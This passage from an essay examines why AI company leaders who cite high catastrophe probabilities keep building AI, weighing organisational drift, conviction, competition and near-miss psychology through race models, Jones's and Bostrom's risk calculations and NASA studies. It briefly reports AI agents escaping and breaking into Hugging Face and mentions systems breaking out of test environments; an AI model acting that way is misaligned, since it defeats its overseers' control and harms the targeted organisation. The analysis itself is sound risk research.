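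NASA's later history supports them. The agency must have known what had gone wrong with *Challenger*, but in 2003 it lost the shuttle *Columbia* after a piece of insulating foam struck it. Foam debris, like seal erosion, had a long history at NASA. Vaughan writes that at a press conference a few days after the accident, the program manager, Ron Dittemore, held up a similar piece of foam, discounted it as a probable cause, and said, "We were comfortable with it."

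But Barkett and colleagues answer only part of the challenge. They give good reasons to think that drift can continue in a company whose leaders know the risk. The critic's point was that such a company may keep going simply because its leaders have decided to. If Amodei believes that building AI is better than leaving it to others, that belief is enough to explain why Anthropic builds it, whether or not Anthropic's standards are also slipping.

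Their claims about awareness are also in some tension. They call the process "invisible to those undergoing it", yet they want companies to name it and train staff to recognize it, which would be pointless if awareness made no difference. They could resolve this by distinguishing awareness of AI risk from awareness of one's own falling standards. A chief executive could talk about extinction every week without noticing that the company now spends ten days on tests that used to take thirty.

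One way to test Barkett and colleagues' claim that structure matters more than awareness would be to compare companies whose leaders sound equally worried but whose safety staff have different powers. The claim is right if standards hold only where safety staff can block a release, and wrong if they hold wherever leaders are worried.

### Leaders as the source of the pressure

A leader who knows the risk fits most easily at the top of Rasmussen's model, setting the gradient. Rasmussen notes that objectives start out general and that the ways to carry them out multiply as the objectives move down an organization. A chief executive might ask for the most capable model in the industry, built safely. By the time this request reaches the people who test for dangerous behavior, it may have become a launch date and a budget. The testers drop a slow test that has never found anything, not knowing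 that another team was relying on it. Nobody on either team has decided to risk a catastrophe, and the chief executive's p(doom) played no part in the decision to drop the test.

Vaughan found this pattern at NASA, where bargains made by officials and politicians narrowed the options that engineers saw as reasonable. The engineers could still want a safe flight as much as ever while finding fewer and fewer ways to get one.

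On this view, the organization drifts even though its leader knows the risk. The leader need not be deceived, but the leader's own conduct still has to be explained by conviction, competition or ideology. Competition may be part of the explanation, since Cook and Rasmussen think that managers influence the gradients without directly controlling them. A chief executive creates pressure but also passes it on from investors and rivals.

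An analyst could make this account impossible to refute by calling anything a leader does a gradient and any lapse lower in the company a response to it. To avoid this, they would have to measure the gradient separately from the lapses. They might predict that a company tests its models for less time when a rival has just released a better one. A memo in which a chief executive ordered a release despite a specific known hazard would count against drift, because it would show that someone chose that risk.

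### A probability doesn't locate the boundary

Leaders may also know how large the risk is without knowing where it lies. Someone who puts the chance of falling through a frozen lake at 20 percent still doesn't know which step will break the ice. *Transgressing the boundaries* (2021), a blog post about Rasmussen and the safety researcher David Woods, points out that Rasmussen's diagram shows both the true boundary of acceptable performance and the boundary as people perceive it. A p(doom) figure doesn't locate either one.

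Woods thinks that a system has several boundaries and that crossing any of them can cause an accident. This view may suit AI better, since executives warn of engineered diseases, loss of control and permanent dictatorship. A single percentage that covers all of these is even less useful for deciding what to avoid.

Someone can be right about the total risk and still not see the accident coming, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a company starts with a safety margin somewhere between 0 and 100 units, and as far as anyone knows every value is equally likely. Commercial pressure is constant, so each release uses up 2 units, and nothing replaces them. The company plans ten releases, which will use 20 units, so the chief executive correctly says there is a 20 percent chance of crossing the boundary.

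The chance that the first release crosses it is only 2 percent. Each uneventful release then rules out the smallest starting margins, so after *n* of them the chance for the next one is 2/(100 − 2*n*). Suppose the margin really started at 37 units, the first ten releases go well, and the company decides to continue:

| Uneventful releases so far | Margin actually left | Best available estimate that the next release crosses the boundary |
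|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37 | 2.0% |
| 5 | 27 | 2.2% |
| 10 | 17 | 2.5% |
| 15 | 7 | 2.9% |
| 18 | 1 | 3.1% |

The nineteenth release crosses the boundary. The best estimate beforehand was about 3 percent, only slightly higher than for the first release. The result depends on the assumption that nothing replaces the lost margin. If safety research restored 2 units after every release, the margin would stop shrinking. An executive who believes AI can be built safely is counting on roughly this.

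Rasmussen gives a further reason to doubt that a p(doom) figure guides daily decisions. He thought that drivers respond to how close they feel to losing control of the car, rather than to "an abstract variable such as 'risk'." He was disagreeing with some traffic researchers, who believed that drivers adjust their behavior to keep their perceived risk constant. AI developers may likewise respond to what they see in front of them, such as a failed test or a system that breaks out of its test environment. But most AI systems give developers less clear feedback than a skidding car gives its driver.

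But people can choose a risk without knowing where the boundary is. The person on the lake has accepted a 20 percent chance of falling through, even without knowing where it would happen. An executive who believes such a figure has likewise accepted the risk of the whole program, or at least the part of that risk the company adds, though perhaps not the risk of any particular release.

This defence of drift also fails if analysts say leaders know the boundary only when they know its exact position. No leader could know that before an accident, so no statement or document could show that drift was the wrong explanation. A fairer test uses limits that companies set for themselves. If a company publishes a threshold, finds that a model exceeds it and releases the model without the promised safeguards, it has knowingly crossed its own boundary.

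### The accepted risk may be what drifts

The level of risk that leaders will accept might itself migrate. In the calculation, the chief executive starts by accepting a 20 percent chance of crossing the boundary in the first ten releases. If those are uneventful, the next ten carry a 25 percent chance, which seems only slightly higher. But at the outset, the twenty releases together had a 40 percent chance of crossing the boundary, and the chief executive might have refused that plan. Cook and Rasmussen describe the same gradual shift in a hospital's working limit.

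*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, a 2017 conference paper, turned this idea into a system dynamics model, a simulation of how quantities change as they feed back on one another. In the model, pressure for better performance makes the boundary of acceptable performance drift until the organization is "flirting with the margin" and runs a very high risk of catastrophic failure. In a variety of scenarios, the simulations reproduced the behavior Rasmussen had described. This is some evidence that his verbal account is coherent, but much weaker evidence about real organizations, because the modelers built the simulation from that account.

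The history of AI warnings fits this idea only in part. Altman and Musk were warning about the danger before they had AI products to sell, so leaders didn't drift into believing in it. They could have gradually become willing to do more despite that belief. Altman is a doubtful example even of this, because OpenAI launched ten months after he called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity, which looks more like a decision than a drift.

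Amodei's change of mind after the Hugging Face incident is consistent with both drift and conviction. Cook and Rasmussen would expect a painful accident to make an organization more cautious, and so would anyone who thinks Amodei responds to evidence. Only later events can distinguish the two explanations. Drift is the better explanation if nothing else goes wrong for two years and the caution fades, even though nobody has found better grounds for thinking the systems safe, while conviction is the better explanation if the caution lasts until safety research improves.

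This version of drift would become unfalsifiable if analysts counted every loosening of standards as drift and every tightening as a temporary interruption. To test it, they would need a record of what a leader had called unacceptable before the question arose. Amodei's promise to stop if he came to believe AI couldn't be built safely is a start, but it doesn't specify what evidence would convince him, so almost any later conduct could be consistent with it.

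### What each explanation predicts

More than one explanation can be true of the same company. A leader might go ahead out of conviction and pass pressure from rivals on to staff who have never thought about p(doom), causing their standards to drift. Evidence of drift in a testing team therefore wouldn't show that the chief executive lacks conviction. The explanations are easier to tell apart when circumstances change, because they predict different responses.

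| Explanation | If rivals verifiably slow down | After a long period without accidents | After strong new evidence of danger | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Standards erode more slowly, but lost margin doesn't return by itself | Standards loosen in small steps, without new evidence of safety | Standards tighten, then loosen again as memory fades | Standards hold for years under heavy pressure, or one explicit decision accounts for the change |
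| Conviction | The leader slows down if rivals were the main reason for hurrying | Little changes unless the evidence of safety improves | The leader slows or stops once the evidence defeats the stated reasons | The stated reasons keep changing but the conduct doesn't |
| Competition | The company slows down too | Safeguards follow what rivals do more than the company's own record | The leader calls for shared limits but won't stop alone | The company keeps racing after rivals have bound themselves, or stops alone at great cost |
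| Ideology | The company keeps building | Believers take the quiet as confirmation | Believers explain the danger away or treat it as a reason to build faster | Believers change course because of the evidence |

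## Formal models of conviction and competition

An executive who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent must hold certain other beliefs to think that building AI is right. Writing the reasoning as a formal model is a good way to identify those beliefs.

### The marginal-risk argument

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 25 percent if a company stays out of AI and 24 percent if it takes part, perhaps because it invents safety methods that its rivals copy. Taking part then looks right. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, reducing its chance by one percentage point would save 80 million lives in expectation. But if the company's entry also makes its rivals hurry, and this adds two points, the chance rises to 26 percent and the company should have stayed out.

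The argument doesn't depend on the total risk. It works equally well whether the company lowers the chance of catastrophe from 90 percent to 89 or from 3 to 2. A high p(doom) therefore neither makes an executive's position incoherent nor justifies it. The justification depends on a difference of a point or two between the risk with the company and the risk without it, and nobody can measure either. Hinton and Yampolskiy disagree about p(doom) by some 80 points, so it would be surprising if anyone could estimate one company's effect on it to within a single point.

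The argument needs at least these premises:

1. Other companies will build advanced AI whether or not this one does.
2. The company makes the outcome safer than it would otherwise be.
3. It doesn't speed up its rivals by enough to cancel that benefit.
4. Its staff and money couldn't reduce the risk more in some other way, such as by campaigning for a pause.
5. Its leaders will notice if any of this stops being true, and will then stop.

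The first premise is much more plausible for a small newcomer than for the leading company. The industry's history counts against the third. Olle Häggström (2025) recounts in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for the benefit of humanity. OpenAI's founders had a similar ideal but didn't trust DeepMind with it, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI later didn't trust OpenAI. Each group could have used the marginal-risk argument sincerely, and each added another company to the race.

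Even if the premises hold for every company, the argument can fail for the companies as a group. Suppose the risk is 2 percent if nobody builds advanced AI and 28 percent if one company does. Each additional company lowers the risk by one percentage point, because the companies check one another's work. With five companies the risk is 24 percent, and each company, taking the other four as given, can truthfully say that the risk would be 25 percent without it. Yet if all five stopped, the risk would fall to 2 percent.

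This kind of conviction therefore depends on competition. A leader who holds it should want a way for everyone to stop at the same time, and should lose the main reason to continue if one appeared.

### How much extinction risk growth could justify

A person can accept the marginal-risk argument and still wish that nobody were building AI. Believing that the benefits justify the whole risk is a bolder conviction. The economist Charles Jones (2023) calculated in *The A.I. Dilemma* how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth.

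In the simpler of his two models, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption per person by *g* = 10 percent and carries a chance *δ* of ending humanity. A planner who gives everyone's welfare equal weight decides how long to keep going. People get utility from consumption *c* according to a standard formula:

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1−*γ*) / (1−*γ*)

Here *γ* measures risk aversion and, in this model, how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Being dead has a utility of zero, and the constant *ū* is included to make being alive better than that. When *γ* is 2, the formula reduces to *ū* − 1/*c*, so utility stays below *ū* however rich people become. When *γ* is 1, economists replace the last term with the logarithm of *c*, which grows without limit.

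The planner should stop when a year of life is worth *g*/*δ* times a year's consumption. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and consumption at about $40,000, so the multiple today is roughly 6. If *δ* is 1 percent, *g*/*δ* is 10, and there is some way to go. As people get richer, additional goods matter less to them and staying alive matters more, so the multiple rises. How fast it rises depends on *γ*:

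| Risk aversion (*γ*) | Years of using the AI | Final consumption (today = 1) | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

The answer is also very sensitive to *δ*. If the danger is 2 percent a year, *g*/*δ* is 5, which is below 6, and the planner shouldn't start in any of the three cases. Jones says he made up both values of *δ*.

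In his second model, the planner faces the whole risk once, when adopting the AI. With *γ* at 2, the planner accepts a risk of up to 4.9 percent for growth of 10 percent a year. Even an AI that made everyone infinitely rich overnight would justify a risk of only 7.1 percent, because utility has a ceiling. But if the AI also halved the death rate, so that people lived 200 years on average instead of 100, the limit for 10 percent growth would rise to 29 percent. With *γ* at 3, the limit would rise from 1.9 to 26.5 percent. Jones explains that longer lives and extinction are "in the same units", since both change people's chances of being alive.

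In Jones's model, a fairly cautious planner would refuse a 25 percent chance of extinction in exchange for wealth but accept it in exchange for much longer lives. This fits Amodei's published reasons fairly well, since he puts so much weight on curing disease. But it is a weaker defence than it looks, because his 25 percent covers more than extinction and he cannot know that AI would halve the death rate. Jones also leaves out the option of waiting until safety research has lowered the risk. If waiting would help, a planner could be wrong to accept a 25 percent risk today, even though it is below the model's 29 percent limit.

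Jones also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each individual faces the same odds. He acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse. Giving more weight to future generations makes his planner accept less risk if AI brings only wealth. If AI also lengthens lives, it can make the planner accept far more, because future people would live longer too. In one version, the highest risk the planner will accept rises above 90 percent.

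### Bostrom on when to launch

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, does consider waiting. He compares AI development to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a dangerous operation, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. The patient may die during the operation but will certainly die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by reversing aging.

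He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If medicine kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching at a risk *x* of killing everyone raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds for any risk below about 97 percent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If a successful launch added only 20 years, the limit would be about 33 percent.

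Bostrom recognizes that the launch can be delayed, so he lets safety research reduce the risk over time. In an example with invented numbers, the risk starts at 25 percent and each year of research removes a tenth of what remains. Waiting one year raises the chance of surviving the launch from 75 to 77.5 percent, while about one person in 40 dies in the meantime. That wait is worth it, but each further year reduces the risk by less, while people keep dying at the same rate. On Bostrom's basic assumptions, the best time to launch is after a little under three years, when the risk is still about 19 percent.

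The best delay in his models is usually a few years at most. It is longer if people care less about the distant future or value their first decades of extra life more than later ones, and shorter if society gives priority to the old, the sick and the poor. He also expects safety research to go fastest just after the dangerous system exists, when researchers can study it, so in many of his scenarios it is best to develop the system quickly and then pause for some months or years before fully deploying it.

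This would give a leader a coherent reason to race while talking about the danger. But Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now and leaves future generations for later work, which is a large omission when the risk is extinction. In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter objected that ordinary people also want things that life-years don't capture, such as for the world not to end, and the person who replied conceded that they do.

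Bostrom also warns that the paper doesn't imply any particular policy, because nobody controls the timing. A pause could come too early and discredit later ones, or push the work toward less scrupulous developers. The same caution applies to using the paper to defend racing. He asks when humanity should launch superintelligence if it could choose the timing, and a company that launches early because a rival might do so first hasn't made that choice for humanity.

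### Whether people at risk have to agree

Häggström asks readers to imagine sitting in a taxi with their two closest relatives as a drawbridge ahead begins to rise. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would decline. Häggström then compares the driver with Altman, who in August 2025 was deciding whether to release the model GPT-5. The benefits and possible losses are far larger in the AI case, and there is no reliable estimate of the probability of disaster. Häggström thinks the comparison makes Altman look worse than the driver, who at least asked his passengers.

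Häggström accepts that any large engineering project would be impossible if each person on Earth had a veto. In *Full speed ahead!*, a response to Bostrom and Amodei, he asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He complains that Bostrom's paper contains "not a word about consent". The complaint is fair, and the surgery comparison makes the omission more awkward, because surgeons need their patients' consent before they operate.

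Another reply is that delay also harms people who haven't agreed to it. Someone with terminal cancer might want to take the risk, and a worldwide ban would prevent that. I think this shows that a public decision would have to weigh the claims of the sick, but not that a few company executives may decide for everybody.

A leader could also fall back on the marginal-risk argument. If a worse driver is about to take the same passengers over the same bridge, a better driver does them a favor by taking the wheel. This seems right if there is no time to ask the passengers and no way to stop the other driver. But it would be a strange reason for the better driver not to ask them, or not to help block the road.

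Häggström raises a further problem with accepting a fixed level of risk. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2 percent chance of extinction from AI development as a whole. If a company and its rivals instead applied that limit to each new model, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

None of this makes conviction incoherent. A leader could believe that the gamble is good for everyone and still be wrong to take it without asking them.

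### A race in which every team knows the danger

Häggström doesn't think ignorance can explain why the companies continue. He suggests that their leaders may think someone else will build AI if they don't, that humanity needs their company to get there first, or that they can handle the alignment problem in time. They may also be following short-term market incentives. He suspects that all four reasons apply. The first and last are about competition, and economists and philosophers have modeled how competition could lead well-informed people to take large risks.

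*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known early model, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

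A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A leader can have an *e* close to 1 without hating the rival, for example if they sincerely believe that the rival's victory would bring permanent dictatorship.

Suppose none of the *n* teams knows any team's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety level by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, so the higher chance of winning raises its expected payoff by *ε* × *se*/*μ*. But it would have won one race in *n* anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. At equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its own choice, the gain and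 the loss are equal. This gives *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or complete safety (*s* = 1) if *μ*/(*en*) is greater than 1.

More teams and more enmity therefore mean less safety. A larger *μ* means more, because skill then decides the race and skimping on precautions gains a team less. With *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
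|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Surprisingly, teams in this model are always safest when they know nothing about their own or their rivals' strength. A team that knows it is well ahead can be careful without losing its lead, but one that knows a rival is close behind will cut precautions to stay in front. When enmity between teams is low, knowing only their own strength can be either safer or more dangerous than knowing everyone's. Adding teams can even reduce the danger if each knows only its own strength and skill matters a great deal.

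Every team in this model knows the danger. With five ignorant teams, the winner has a 60 percent chance of causing a disaster, yet each team still does best by keeping its precautions where they are. Halving the enmity would cut the risk to 20 percent. So a leader's convictions about rivals help to set the pressure of competition, and the two are hard to separate even in a very simple model.

### What "we would slow if others did" implies

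People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both slowed down. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) derives this dilemma by assuming that countries care more about being ahead of a rival than about absolute safety. A country that pauses alone then falls behind, so every country cuts its safety work to the minimum.

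In an assurance game, each side would rather slow down if it could be sure the other would too, and races only for fear of being left behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use the first column of payoffs below in *Against racing to AGI* to illustrate a view they reject. They write about countries, but the same reasoning applies to companies. The second column adds a 50 percent chance that racing destroys whatever the racer would have gained.

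| What the two companies do | Prisoner's dilemma (A, B) | Assurance game (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| A races, B slows down | 4, 0 | 2, 0 |
| A slows down, B races | 0, 4 | 0, 2 |
| Both race | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

If B slows down, racing gets A 4 instead of 3 in the prisoner's dilemma, but 2 instead of 3 in the assurance game. A company that would really slow down if its rivals did is therefore in an assurance game. With these payoffs, it should slow down once it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same, so it mostly needs a way to check what the rival is doing. In a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement also needs penalties.

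With these numbers, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game once the chance of losing everything by racing exceeds 25 percent. The match with Amodei's figure is a coincidence, since only the order of the payoffs is meaningful. But in general, a greater danger from racing moves the game in this direction, which makes a promise to slow down more believable from executives who believe their own warnings. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to two states and finds thresholds for the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence at which a moratorium is in each side's own interest.

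A company's statements alone can't show which game it is in. In both columns, A gains if B slows down, whatever A plans to do, so a company that intended to race would have the same reason to call for restraint. Support for a binding treaty doesn't distinguish the games either, because players in a prisoner's dilemma would also sign one. It would be much better evidence if a company slowed down after its rivals had verifiably done so, with no penalty for refusing.

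Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the prisoner's dilemma exaggerates the case for racing. They doubt two of its supporters' assumptions, that the first country to build human-level AI could dominate all the others and that its opponents are already racing. They accept that racing might make sense against an opponent that was certain to race, but point out that when one country races, the other becomes more likely to do so.

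### Race models since 2025

Recent models differ on whether a shared danger restrains anyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that it doesn't. If a company would lose everything in a catastrophe no matter who caused it, it faces the same loss whether it moves first or lets a rival move first. The loss therefore cancels out when the company compares the two options, leaving only the prize. This result assumes that the company's own choice has no effect on the likelihood of a catastrophe.

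In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), that choice matters. Their two firms can change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a steady pace that neither controls. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk rises the further ahead it gets. The firms care only about profit.

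When the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium and the firms can't sustain a lasting joint pause. When it's high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing is. Under pacing, a firm that falls behind catches up, and the leader stops at a chosen distance beyond safety research and waits. At intermediate hazard levels, both are possible, and the firms may race only because each expects the other to, much as in an assurance game.

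If this is roughly right, competition doesn't excuse racing at every level of danger. A leader who thought the hazard was high enough would pause while in front, even if they cared only about profit. One who says the danger is enormous and races anyway must either think it falls in the lower or middle range for the firm's own decisions or have a motive that the model leaves out. We can't tell which from a stated risk of 25 percent, because the model uses a rate of danger over time and how that rate is connected to the firm's speed.

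Fudenberg and Koh also find that hiding capabilities makes pacing harder, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival responds. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that ignorance was safest. But in their model, teams choose a safety level only once, so knowing that a rival is close can only lead them to lower it. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can react to each other's moves, so a firm has less to gain from cheating if it knows its rival would notice and respond. Their setting looks more realistic, since AI companies release models repeatedly.

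Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure why companies go too fast. In the model, three labs divide their computing power between customers, safety research and making AI more capable. The period that matters runs from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Racing labs complete this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that set the best pace for the three labs together, they would take 69 months and the chance would be about 4 percent.

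Gan separates two causes of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. Each lab bears only part of the danger that its speed adds, and each wants to win the contest for commercial leadership. Removing the contest first closes more than 90 percent of the gap if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, and 69 percent of it if that chance is 25 percent. The contest's share is smaller if Gan removes the other cause first. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap in the more dangerous case and 44 percent in the less dangerous one.

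If one lab adopts the slower pace alone, it achieves much less than a rule for all three would, because its rivals slow down only part of the way. This supports executives' claim that they can't fix the problem by themselves. But restraint by one lab still does some good, at least in this model.

These figures are less solid than they look. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would put half their computing power into capability research. The model can therefore show how strong the contest would have to be to make labs race, but not that the contest is why they race.

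### The most optimistic developer

Race models assume that developers want to win. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that too many risky projects would go ahead even if everyone wanted only the common good.

Suppose five people are each thinking of founding an AI company, and a new company would raise the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points. They don't know this, and their estimates are +5, +3.5, +2, +0.5 and −1, which average exactly 2. The four who think the company would raise the risk stay out, and the fifth, who thinks it would lower the risk by 1 point, founds it. This founder can then sincerely make the marginal-risk argument that the chance of catastrophe is 25 percent without the company and 24 percent with it.

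Bostrom and colleagues assume that each person estimates a project's value with some random error. If the true value is one standard deviation of that error below zero, a single well-meaning person will wrongly go ahead 16 percent of the time. If five people decide independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 58 percent, and it keeps rising as more people become able to act.

The people who run AI companies are therefore a selected group. Their belief that taking part makes things safer is weak evidence that it does, because people who believed the opposite mostly didn't start AI companies. The selection is on beliefs about the company's own effect, not on p(doom), which is one reason founders can be both unusually worried about AI and unusually confident in themselves.

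A person who understood this could correct for it. Similarly, the highest bidder at an auction has probably overestimated what the prize is worth, so sensible bidders lower their bids. Under one set of assumptions, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of four people should act only if the project looks at least one standard deviation better than neutral. The four could also vote, but a vote among those able to build would leave out everyone who had decided the project was a bad idea and so never acquired the means. A poll of AI executives would have the same flaw.

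The curse also works against restraint when companies try to stop. If a pause works only when every company joins, the company with the lowest opinion of it decides whether it happens.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, criticizes the argument, observing that people tend to raise it when they want to stop someone else from doing something. Bostrom and colleagues concede that acting alone may have done more good than harm historically, and discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers when most colleagues with access presumably would not have. The model also fits AI imperfectly. It assumes that a project's value doesn't depend on who carries it out, while AI founders usually claim that it matters a great deal who builds the technology. Founders also talk to one another and read the same essays, so their errors are hardly independent. If they all overestimate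 what a careful company can achieve, averaging their views won't correct the error.

### Competition as a gradient

Race models explain where some of the commercial pressure in Rasmussen's model comes from. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, this pressure grows with the number of rivals and with how much each would mind losing. They also suggest that real teams might reach the equilibrium through what they call a ratchet effect, gradually cutting safety as their rivals do the same. Someone who watched only one of those teams would see standards slip in small, locally sensible steps, as Rasmussen describes.

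Competition is mostly the migration model's gradient viewed at a higher level. It doesn't compete with drift as an explanation of why a testing team drops a slow test, but it does for the chief executive's choice, which the migration model leaves unexplained. Fear of losing can affect people at either level. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), it helped push ordinary participants toward unsafe choices.

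The two accounts also differ about what happens after competitive pressure falls. If five teams with *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1 merged into two, and none knew any team's capability, their safety level would immediately return from 0.4 to 1. Rasmussen would expect a slower recovery or none, because by then the people who ran the old tests may have left and their replacements may think the shorter tests are normal.

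The modelers chose the preferences and worked out what would follow, so the models don't show that any executive reasons this way. Several quite different sets of preferences lead to the same conduct. A company that races at a stated risk of 25 percent could have a leader who expects AI to double human lifespans, one who dreads a rival's victory, one who is the most optimistic of five well-meaning founders, or one who wants to be rich and has never done the calculation.

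## Experiments and interviews on how people act on a known risk

In the race models, every player knows the chance of disaster and acts on it, but real people may know a probability and behave as if it were lower. An AI company leader who has said the chance of catastrophe is 25 percent might therefore still drift, though drift would be unlikely if the leader kept that number in mind at every decision.

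### Lucky escapes on Mars

*How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) defines a near miss as an event in which chance helped to avert a failure. For example, a driver who runs a red light and happens to meet no traffic has had a near miss.

In the first study, students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and lower only after a failure. If investors judge AI executives the same way, those who release a dangerous model and avoid harm by luck will get about as much credit as those who release a safe one.

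In later studies, Dillon and Tinsley asked participants to choose between safer and riskier ways of operating a Mars rover. Everyone received the same failure data, but only one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. In a version for students, participants entered the rover's operations day by day, could look up estimates of the damage to its wheels, and knew how their pay would depend on the results. Those who had read about near misses were more inclined to choose the riskier option.

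Feeling safer after a lucky escape can be reasonable, because someone who doesn't know the true odds should learn from experience. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether such learning could explain their results. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a drive over rough ground has either a 5 percent or a 35 percent chance of wrecking the rover, and the two are equally likely, so the best estimate is 20 percent. After one uneventful drive, the estimate should fall to about 17 percent. Suppose instead that the rover slides to the edge of a crater and stops there, which happens on 10 percent of drives if the ground is fairly safe and on 40 percent if it's dangerous. The estimate should then rise to 29 percent, even though the rover is undamaged.

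But the participants hadn't necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability. Dillon and Tinsley distinguish the statistical risk, which a person can calculate, from the risk the person feels. They concluded that near misses reduce the felt risk and that this leads people to take more chances, even if the calculated figure stays the same. They speculate that one can change without the other because people calculate by following rules but feel danger by association.

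This could easily happen to an AI executive. The executive could sincerely give a p(doom) of 25 percent every year while each uneventful release made the next one feel less dangerous. The level of risk the executive accepts would then drift, and neither the executive nor an interviewer who asked only for the p(doom) would notice.

The Mars studies differ greatly from the decisions of an AI company. The participants risked an imaginary rover and, in the student version, some of their pay. A person who thinks their own family might die has a much stronger reason to keep the estimated risk in mind. But an executive has years of uneventful releases to relax, and earns far more from each one than the students could. I'd guess that the effect is weaker for extinction than for a rover but doesn't vanish, though this kind of experiment can't settle that.

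### Two ways to read the same escape

Whether a near miss makes people bolder depends on how they interpret it. On the website PreventionWeb, Dillon gives the example of a hurricane that weakens just before it reaches a city. The residents can treat it as evidence that hurricanes are a serious threat or as evidence that they needn't worry. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* that people who interpret it the second way, as a disaster that didn't occur, "illegitimately underestimate the danger" the next time and take more risk (quoted in Schneier, 2015, *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*).

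The break-in at Hugging Face was a near miss if the agents did no worse partly because of luck. Amodei took it as a warning rather than as evidence that escaped AI agents do only limited damage. This is the response one would hope for from a leader who was already worried, and it suggests that stating a high p(doom) may help after all, by bringing the alarming interpretation to mind first. However, this is only one case, and the agents belonged to a competitor.

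Expertise seems to offer little protection against the influence of near misses. Newswise reported on studies of flooding and hurricanes by Dillon, Tinsley and colleagues, whose participants included both professional risk experts and members of the public. People who had experienced a near miss were less inclined to protect themselves, for instance by buying flood insurance or evacuating. These decisions resemble an executive's in that the danger was to the person deciding, not to equipment. They differ in that a homeowner who skips insurance has no rival who gains from it.

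Most of these studies come from the same group of researchers, but *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events* (Kirshner, 2021) is separate work. It attributes the effect to base-rate neglect, the habit of giving too little weight to how often something happens in general. Kirshner ran four studies to test the theory that people neglect base rates more when they think concretely, because they focus on the details of the particular case. If this is right, an engineer who spends the week looking at one model's test results might be more prone to the effect than a chief executive who thinks about AI in general terms. The executive's p(doom) would then have little influence on how the person reviewing a strange result decides whether it matters.

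Peter Madsen, a business professor, and colleagues examined two decades of anomalies on NASA's unmanned missions. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) reports that the agency was less likely to recognize near misses when its safety climate was poor, and more likely when leaders stressed safety over other goals and emphasized the significance of the project. AI executives certainly emphasize the significance of their projects, but it is harder to tell from what they say whether they put safety above other goals. The NASA data also track whether people reported near misses, and a company can report one and still launch.

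### Managers who don't decide by probabilities

The near-miss studies suggest that a risk estimate can affect people's decisions less over time, and research on managers suggests that it may have had little effect to begin with.

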